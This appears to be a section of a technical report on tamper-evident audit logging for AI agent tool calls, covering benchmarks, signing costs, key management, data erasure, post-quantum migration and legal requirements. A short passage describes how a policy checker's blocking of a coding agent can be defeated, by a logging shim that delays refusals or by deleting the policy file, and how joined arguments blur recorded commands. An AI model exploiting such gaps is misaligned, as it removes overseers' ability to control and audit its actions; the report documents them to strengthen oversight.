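*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) reports the slowest figures. CATP is a program that checks tool calls by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex against a policy. It stores each decision before the call is allowed to run, and can later issue a signed receipt for that decision.

| System | Work included in the timing | Median time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Formatting, hashing and storing a record, with one signature per 100 records | 0.048 ms | 512 bytes |
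| Sello, creating a receipt | Encrypting and signing it, and adding it to a mock log on the same machine | 0.454 ms | 467 bytes |
| Sello, checking a receipt | Checking the log's proof and the signature, then decrypting | 0.281 ms | |
| CATP, issuing a receipt | Starting the program, re-checking the log, exporting a record and signing | 183.6 ms | 977 bytes |
| CATP, checking a receipt | Starting the program, then checking the exported record and the signature | 174.4 ms | |

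Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per record for plain logging. Agent Flight Recorder therefore adds about 27 microseconds, although their summary reports the full 48 as added time. Of the 240 extra bytes, 204 come from the more detailed record format, not from hashes.

The median leaves out nearly all the signing. The record that closes each batch of 100 takes about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. That averages 0.3 milliseconds per record across the batch, about six times the median. An operator can do this work in the background so that the agent does not wait. On 38 events from real programming runs, the system added only about 14 microseconds, because those records had fewer fields than the artificial ones in the main test.

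Encrypting a Sello receipt adds 48 bytes to its 234-byte contents. Figuera ran the test on a laptop that was busy with other work, and did not measure how long it takes to reach a public log. Figuera suggests that the service answer the agent before submitting the receipt. The agent then doesn't have to wait for the submission, but a crash between the two steps could lose the receipt.

CATP is slow largely because each command starts the program from scratch. With no policy to apply, the program needed about 140 milliseconds to start and answer. Zhou does not subtract this from the receipt timings, because the commands differ, but start-up probably accounts for most of the time measured. Issuing a receipt also means checking the log again, and the exported file contains every record from the start of the day to the chosen one. The test file was 978 bytes, so the log was probably very short.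 On a busy day, receipts would take longer to issue and the files would be larger. A service that runs permanently and stores the latest hash it has checked would avoid most of this work.

The agent waits for the policy check and the record of the decision, but not for a CATP receipt. The check and the record added about 85 milliseconds to a tool call, partly because the program forces the record to disk before it responds. Handling calls one after another, the program processed about 4.3 a second, or some 370,000 a day, which is plenty for one person's coding agent but far too few for a busy gateway.

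### What happens under heavy load

A logging system that is fast on average may still lose records at busy moments. Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro, their logger for operating-system events, with three other systems in seven stress tests:

| System | Protection | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | None | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with MACs added | MACs | 9.8–52.1% |
| QuickLog2 | MACs | 30.9–98.0% |
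| Nitro | MACs | 0–2.2% |

Work logged with QuickLog2 also used between 16% and 895% more processor time than the same work without logging. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower with ordinary applications. These figures do not apply directly to signatures, which are slower.

The second row is the most useful for anyone planning to add protection to an existing logger. eAudit lost few records on its own, but it lost up to half after Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's MAC method. Nitro avoids this by using separate keys for each processor core, moving records out of memory less often, and keeping them short. In one test, its records averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

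A variant called Nitro-R saves more time by dropping repeated records before computing their MACs. This would be a bad idea for the invoice agent, because a second identical payment may be what the auditor is looking for. For financial systems, Zhao and colleagues recommend the version that keeps every record.

Few agents produce events at close to the rate in these tests, but a gateway serving thousands of agents might. Its operator should send it a known number of calls at peak load and count the records that arrive.

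### A budget for 10 million records a day

Suppose a large operator's agents write 10 million records a day, an average of 116 a second. At 512 bytes each, the records take up 5.1 gigabytes a day. The table shows what signing adds, assuming a cautious 0.1 milliseconds of processor time for each Ed25519 signature.

| Cost per day | Signing every record | Signing batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
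| Processor time, Ed25519 | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Storage, Ed25519 (64 bytes each) | 640 MB | 6.4 MB |
| Storage, ML-DSA-65 (3,309 bytes each) | 33.1 GB | 331 MB |
| Cloud signing fee, elliptic-curve keys | $150 | $1.50 |

One processor core could sign all 10 million records with Ed25519 and be idle for most of the day. Even at Sello's 0.454 milliseconds per record, which includes encryption, the work would take only 76 minutes. An auditor would need about 53 minutes of processor time to check all the Sello receipts.

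Storage matters more with ML-DSA-65, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures would take up 12 terabytes a year, more than six times as much space as the records themselves. Ed25519 signatures would take up 234 gigabytes. A JSON log has to store signatures as text, which makes them a third larger. ML-DSA-65's signing time also varies, because the signer discards unsuitable results and tries again, making about five attempts on average, so an operator should test the slowest signing times as well as the average.

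Signing records in batches removes most of this overhead. At this volume, a batch of 100 fills in under a second, so records do not stay unsigned for long. To check a single record, an auditor needs about seven hashes, which total 224 bytes and are small compared with an ML-DSA-65 signature. For a log of this size, it makes sense to sign each record with Ed25519 and each batch with ML-DSA-65.

Publishing checkpoints on a blockchain can cost far more than signing. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the price of anchoring 100,000 records, in batches of 100, at $2.30 on a cheap layer-2 network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work, on a test network and assumed the prices:

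```
cost = anchors × gas per anchor × price of gas × price of ether

layer 2:   1,000 × 91,800 × 0.01 gwei × $2,500 = $2.30
Ethereum:  1,000 × 91,800 × 30 gwei   × $2,500 = $6,885
```

A gwei is a billionth of an ether. Both prices change constantly, and the calculation leaves out the separate fee that many layer-2 networks charge for posting data to the main chain.

At the same prices, anchoring every batch of 100 records would cost this operator $230 a day on layer 2 and $688,500 a day on Ethereum. But a busy log does not need an anchor for every batch. Anchoring once a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on layer 2 or $9,900 a day on Ethereum, and would leave records exposed for about a minute.

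### Renting a key from a cloud provider

The $150 in the budget is the price of AWS Key Management Service, which holds private keys and signs on request. AWS charges 15 cents per 10,000 elliptic-curve signatures and a dollar a month for each key, and its free allowance does not cover this kind of key. Signing every record would cost about $55,000 a year, and signing batches of 100 about $550. AWS also rents dedicated hardware security modules at $1.60 an hour. Two of them cost $76.80 a day, which is cheaper than Key Management Service above about 5 million signatures a day, provided they can handle the load and the operator has staff to run them.

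AWS also limits how many requests per second each customer can make, and rejects requests above the limit. The limit depends on the type of key and the region, and customers can ask for a higher one. An operator should compare the limit with the busiest second of the day, not the average. If the agents write their 10 million records in eight working hours, they need an average of 347 signatures a second, and well above that at peak times. Signing in batches of 100 would reduce the average to three or four a second. Each request also has to cross the network, which takes longer than computing the signature.

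AWS's signing service accepts at most 4 kilobytes of data per request, and AWS tells customers to hash anything longer before sending it. But AWS's *Key spec reference* lists separate Ed25519 modes for complete messages and hashes, and a verifier that expects ordinary Ed25519 will reject a signature made in the hash mode, even if the record is unaltered. Records that contain only hashes of long inputs and outputs will usually fit within the 4-kilobyte limit.

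AWS added ML-DSA in June 2025, partly for customers whose signatures must remain valid for years (AWS, 2025), and Ed25519 that November (AWS, 2025), so an operator can use the same service for both methods.

### Work that the benchmarks leave out

Staff time spent investigating failed checks probably costs more than signing. If one check in a million fails for a harmless reason, such as a changed number format, the operator in the budget would have ten failures a day. Somebody has to investigate each one, because a real attack would look the same at first. At half an hour each, that is five hours of work a day. If staff start to ignore failed checks, the signatures lose most of their value.

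A verifier can also accept records that it should reject. Zhou prepared 13 test receipts, all with valid signatures, most of which contradicted the log or lacked the necessary evidence. CATP's verifier wrongly accepted five. One of these gave a different decision from the log record it referred to. The verifier had checked the signature and the log separately but had not compared all the fields. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the verifier handled all 13 correctly. An operator who fixes such a fault has to check old receipts again, and should note which version of the verifier produced each earlier result.

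Software that reads a tool call before signing can also lose information. Commands often consist of separate arguments, and CATP's software for Codex joined them with spaces. A command with the single argument "a b" therefore produced the same record as one with the two arguments "a" and "b", although the two gave different output. The signature would be valid in both cases, but an auditor could not tell which command the agent had requested. Zhou used constructed inputs and did not show that anyone could exploit the fault. The harness should record the arguments as a list, exactly as it received them.

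The operator must also keep track of signing keys. If 100 machines each change their key every hour, they produce 876,000 public keys a year. These take up only 28 megabytes, but the operator must be able to show which machine used each key, and when. Dalugoda's tokens expire after 24 hours by default, so verifiers soon stop needing an old key, but the operator of an audit log may have to keep old keys for ten years, along with a verifier that still runs.

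### When signing fails

The operator also has to decide what the agent should do when it cannot get a signature or store a record. CATP blocks the tool call. Zhou tested this by making the log's files read-only, and the program blocked the action. Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent continue when the blockchain is unreachable. This is reasonable because the record already exists locally and only its outside checkpoint is late.

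An attacker can cause an outage by overloading the key service. If every agent stops during the outage, the whole business halts, and if agents carry on without records, the attacker can act unobserved. The best compromise is to decide for each type of action whether it can continue during an outage. For example, the invoice agent could go on reading invoices while the harness links the new records in a hash chain and signs them later, but it should not pay anyone until signing works again.

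A rule that blocks actions needs testing with the real agent. Zhou found that a small logging program placed between CATP and Codex could stop refusals from taking effect. The program held CATP's answer until CATP had finished, and by then Codex had stopped listening. CATP also blocks nothing if it finds no policy file, so anyone who can delete that file can turn off blocking.

### Erasing personal data from a signed log

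Signed records are hard to correct or shorten. Dalugoda's tokens keep the authorising person's identity in a separate block to make it easy to remove, but the signature covers that block, so removing it makes the check fail. Dalugoda proposes labelling the shortened token "audit-only" and not presenting it for checking, which gives up the signature's protection.

An operator can avoid this by keeping personal data out of the signed record from the start. For record 4, the confirmation email, the procedure would be:

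1. The harness creates a random encryption key for the recipient and a random salt for the email.
2. It encrypts the email and the salt, and stores them outside the log.
3. It hashes the email together with the salt, puts the hash in record 4 and signs the record.
4. If the recipient later requests erasure, the operator destroys the key, including every backup of it.

As with Kodathala's gateway, the signature and the hash chain remain valid. Destroying the key also makes the salt unreadable, so nobody can check a guess at the email's contents against the hash.

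Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each record from the batch key. This makes it easy to give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand. But deleting one record's key has no effect, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or replace the batch's key material. The operator also has to make sure that nobody can recreate the batch key from the master secret. Independent random keys avoid this problem. At 32 bytes each, even a separate key for each of 10 million daily records would take up only 320 megabytes a day.

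Destroying the key may still not count as erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether it does depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. The unencrypted part of record 4 still shows when the agent sent an email, and record 3 may show the account number of a supplier who works alone. An auditor who received the key earlier may have kept a readable copy. A regulator might also object that the encrypted email still exists and that someone may one day break the encryption.

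That last concern applies especially to Sello because anyone can copy its encrypted receipts from a public log and keep them. The owner cannot withdraw the receipts and can make them unreadable only by destroying a private key that opens all of them. Sello's encryption relies on an elliptic curve, as Ed25519 does.

### The weaknesses reported in late 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which include ML-DSA. Both companies now plan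 to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Others have gone slightly further. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA, an older public-key method, or elliptic curves. That would include Ed25519 and ECDSA, but Prince gave no technical details, and the joint statement does not mention forged signatures. Operators have good reason to prepare a replacement for Ed25519, but there is no public evidence that anyone can forge its signatures today.

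Two other results are easy to confuse with these. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. More recently, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the newer puzzles, but not those in use today. Anthropic and OpenAI say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

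ML-DSA also relies on lattices, so a log that adopts it may later need to change algorithms again. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA wants systems that can swap one algorithm for another. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also sees a greater need for adaptable defences, though she does not think the findings show current encryption failing.

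### Renewing the protection of old records

Switching to a new signature method protects new records but does nothing for old ones. Once somebody can forge Ed25519 signatures, a valid signature on record 3 no longer shows that the harness made it. The operator therefore has to renew the protection while the old method is still sound:

1. Check the existing signatures and note any failures.
2. Build a Merkle tree over the old records, together with their signatures, public keys and outside checkpoints.
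3. Sign the root with a newer method, such as ML-DSA-65.
4. Have an outside party date the signed root, also using a method that is still sound.

An auditor in 2035 would check the new signature and its outside date first, then the Ed25519 signature on record 3. The old signature would still count, because the outside date shows that it existed before anyone could forge it. Without that date, the operator could forge old records after the break and claim to have renewed them in time. RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007, sets out a similar procedure for long-term archives.

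Renewal takes little computation because a single signature can cover the whole archive. A year of records in the budget example comes to about 1.9 terabytes. A machine that reads and hashes a gigabyte a second would process them in about half an hour, plus some time for the old signatures.

A weakened hash function causes more trouble. If somebody can create a second payment order with the same hash as the original, record 3 matches both, and re-signing it would not help. The operator has to rehash the original payment order with a stronger function, which is possible only if it has kept the original. If it has erased the data on request, it has only the old hash.

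For new records, an operator can sign each batch with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65, which adds 337 megabytes a day in the example. The verifier must then require both signatures, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker needs to break only the weaker method. To guard against a future weakness in lattice-based methods such as ML-DSA, the operator could also sign one root an hour with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, which is too large for every record, but one an hour adds less than 200 kilobytes a day.

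Each record should name its signature method, and the verifier should check that method against its own list of acceptable methods, with a final date for each. After the final date for Ed25519, the verifier should accept an Ed25519 signature only if a renewal or an outside checkpoint shows that the record existed before that date, regardless of the date in the record.

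## What laws and standards require

None of the main rules that apply to AI logs requires an operator to sign every record. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to keep logs but does not mention tampering with them. The rules that address tampering are older and cover computer records in general, and most let the operator choose how to protect the records.

### The AI Act's articles on logs

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging only for high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check, such as certain medical devices. Others perform tasks listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people who apply for credit. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably in neither group, so the Act may not require the firm using it to keep a log.

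The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and supervise its daily operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

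Article 19 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which is usually the operator. Each must keep only the logs under its control. Six months might not have been enough for Anthropic's January 2026 incident, which came to light only in August.

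None of the three articles mentions alteration, integrity, hashes or signatures. An operator could keep its logs in an ordinary database that administrators can edit and still comply with the wording. A lawyer could reasonably argue that such a log does not ensure the "traceability" that Article 12 requires, but the article ties the level of traceability to the system's purpose and does not specify who may change a log. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, and could settle the question there.

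Other readings of Article 12 focus on what a log should contain. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each use of the model and tracking versions of its data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from supervision that nobody carried out. Recording all of this would not by itself prevent an operator from changing the records later.

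The Act may also indirectly affect how operators protect logs. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, and Article 13 requires those instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect and store logs. So if the instructions call for write-once storage or regular signature checks, the deployer must comply.

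An operator also risks a fine if it gives the authorities a falsified log. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, lets the EU's AI Office fine the operators it supervises for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and order them to retain data. However, the Office would first have to discover that somebody had changed the log, and the Act does not require any technology that would reveal this.

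The closest EU rule may be in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. It requires them to protect stored data against changes the user has not authorised, and to report corrupted data. This should help against intruders, but it is much less useful against an operator, who is often the user and can authorise the change.

### When the duties begin

Contrary to what some vendors tell customers, the AI Act does not require tamper-evident logs, and its logging requirements did not take effect in August 2026.

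The date was correct until shortly before it arrived. The original Act set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days earlier, and postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

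Article 1, point 40, of the amending regulation sets the new dates for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. None of the regulation's 43 points changes the wording of those three articles. The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates, but a copy of the site's *Article 19* page still gives the old date, 2 August 2026. Anyone checking a deadline should use the Official Journal.

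The way vendors present their products may lead people to misread the legal duty. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* correctly describes the article as requiring automatic logging, then offers hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures as the company's way to meet that requirement. Those features may be worth buying, but a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that the law requires them.

Some high-risk systems may be exempt from the logging duties even after the new dates. If a system was already on the market before then, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 12 for years, but if a public authority uses it, the deadline is 2 August 2030.

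The Commission can also limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to products whose own safety laws offer at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties this affects.

### Two unfinished logging standards

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can also comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

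Two standards deal with logging, one of which is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The standard had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The European edition will take longer, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists a publication date of June 2027.

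The second, prEN 18229-1, is the draft European standard written for the Act. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated it for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* confirms that it is meant to become a harmonised standard. According to the draft's cover, the text may change without notice and should not be called a European Standard yet.

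Most of prEN 18229-1 is about choosing which events to log. Separate clauses deal with hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after release, and remote biometric identification. The clause headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy" shares a page with the start of several other clauses, so it is too short to set out a full method for signing records or managing keys. The draft also makes parts of ISO/IEC 24970 compulsory for anyone who follows it, so requirements on protection could also come from there.

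Until both texts are final, a vendor cannot truthfully claim that a product meets "the EU logging standard". Operators buying a system now would do better to ask for logs they can export in full, with the original bytes, so they can add whatever protection the final standards require.

### A draft that requires tamper-evident records

The clearest requirement is in IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft by Kasselman and colleagues on how AI agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. The July 2026 text, which has no legal force, states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". By 9 September, the IETF's working group on identity for software had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

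The July text does not explain how to make records tamper-evident. Signatures, a hash chain with outside checkpoints, or MACs checked by a separate team could all qualify. IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), an individual draft, points out that the text defines no signed record of the decision to allow or refuse an action. Two operators could therefore follow the July text and produce logs that no single verifier can check.

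The minimum log contents set out in the draft clearly cover record 2, the policy check. It is less clear whether they cover the bank's reply in record 3, but the draft separately requires enough monitoring to reconstruct what an agent did.

In IETF documents, "MUST" in capitals marks something a system has to do to conform to the document. It does not create a legal duty. The working group can still rewrite or drop the sentence, and companies are free to ignore even a finished IETF standard unless a law or a contract refers to it. The draft leaves the criteria for compliance to each organisation, industry and jurisdiction. The individual drafts on signed receipts do not create a legal duty either, and they have even less standing. A customer who wants tamper-evident records can already write the requirement into a contract, preferably naming the method and whoever will hold the checkpoints.

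### Brokers' records in the United States

Financial regulators have dealt with altered records for much longer. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, preserve their business records, whatever software creates them. The rule probably covers a chatbot's messages to customers about trades, but it may not cover an agent's internal tool calls. Firms must keep many communications for three years and some other records for six, far longer than the AI Act's minimum.

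From 1997 the SEC's rule allowed firms to keep electronic records only in write-once storage. Since a 2022 amendment, firms may instead keep a complete audit trail that records the time of every change and deletion and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. A firm that chooses this option must also be able to re-create the original record.

Suppose a broker's employee tries to change a recorded payment from $9,400 to $4,900. Write-once storage blocks the change. Under the alternative, the system may allow the change but must keep both amounts, the time and the employee's name.

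A signature alone would not satisfy either option, because nobody could recover the 9,400 from it. An unsigned database that keeps every earlier version could comply. The rule lists signatures among the things an audit trail must maintain, but it does not require firms to sign each record.

The broker's own system writes the audit trail, so an administrator who can edit the trail could remove the evidence. The SEC addresses this partly through supervision. For example, a senior officer with access to the records, or an outside company, must formally commit to giving regulators the records.

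### Controls for US government systems

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies must use it for most of their systems, and many private companies adopt it voluntarily or because a government contract requires it. NIST sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a security failure could cause, and recommends a set of controls for each level.

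NIST's control AU-9 applies at all three impact levels. It requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert staff when it detects any of these. High-impact systems must also store their logs on a physically separate system, which is almost the same as central collection. They must also use cryptography to protect the logs' integrity, and NIST gives the example of a signed hash that people can check with a public key.

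This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring signed logs, but it does not require a signature on every record. A signed Merkle root for each batch would fit NIST's example, as would CloudTrail's hourly digest files. The wording also seems to allow MACs, although they are weak evidence for outsiders.

Control AU-10, on non-repudiation, applies only at the high level. It requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed actions the organisation has chosen to cover. NIST names digital signatures as one way to provide that evidence. An AI agent is a process acting for somebody, so an agency could cover every payment its AI agents make.

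If a manager approves a payment and the harness signs the record of the approval, the manager can still claim that the harness fabricated the record. The evidence is much stronger if the manager signs the approval with a key that nobody else can use.

### Where central storage is enough

| Rule | Who must follow it | Can central storage meet it? | Does it call for signatures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, if the system records events automatically | No |
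| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Yes, with write-once storage or a full history of changes | Not for each record |
| NIST AU-9, basic control | US federal agencies | Yes, with restricted access and alerts | No |
| NIST AU-9, cryptographic protection | US federal agencies, for high-impact systems | Only with added cryptography | Signed hashes are NIST's example |
| NIST AU-10 | US federal agencies, for high-impact systems | Not by itself | In practice usually yes, for the chosen actions |
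| IETF agent-identity draft | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Only if changes can be detected | It leaves the method open |

An operator subject to several of these rules can usually meet them with one central store if it sets a separate retention period for each type of record. A single long period would satisfy the SEC but could conflict with data protection law, which limits how long the operator may keep personal data it no longer needs.
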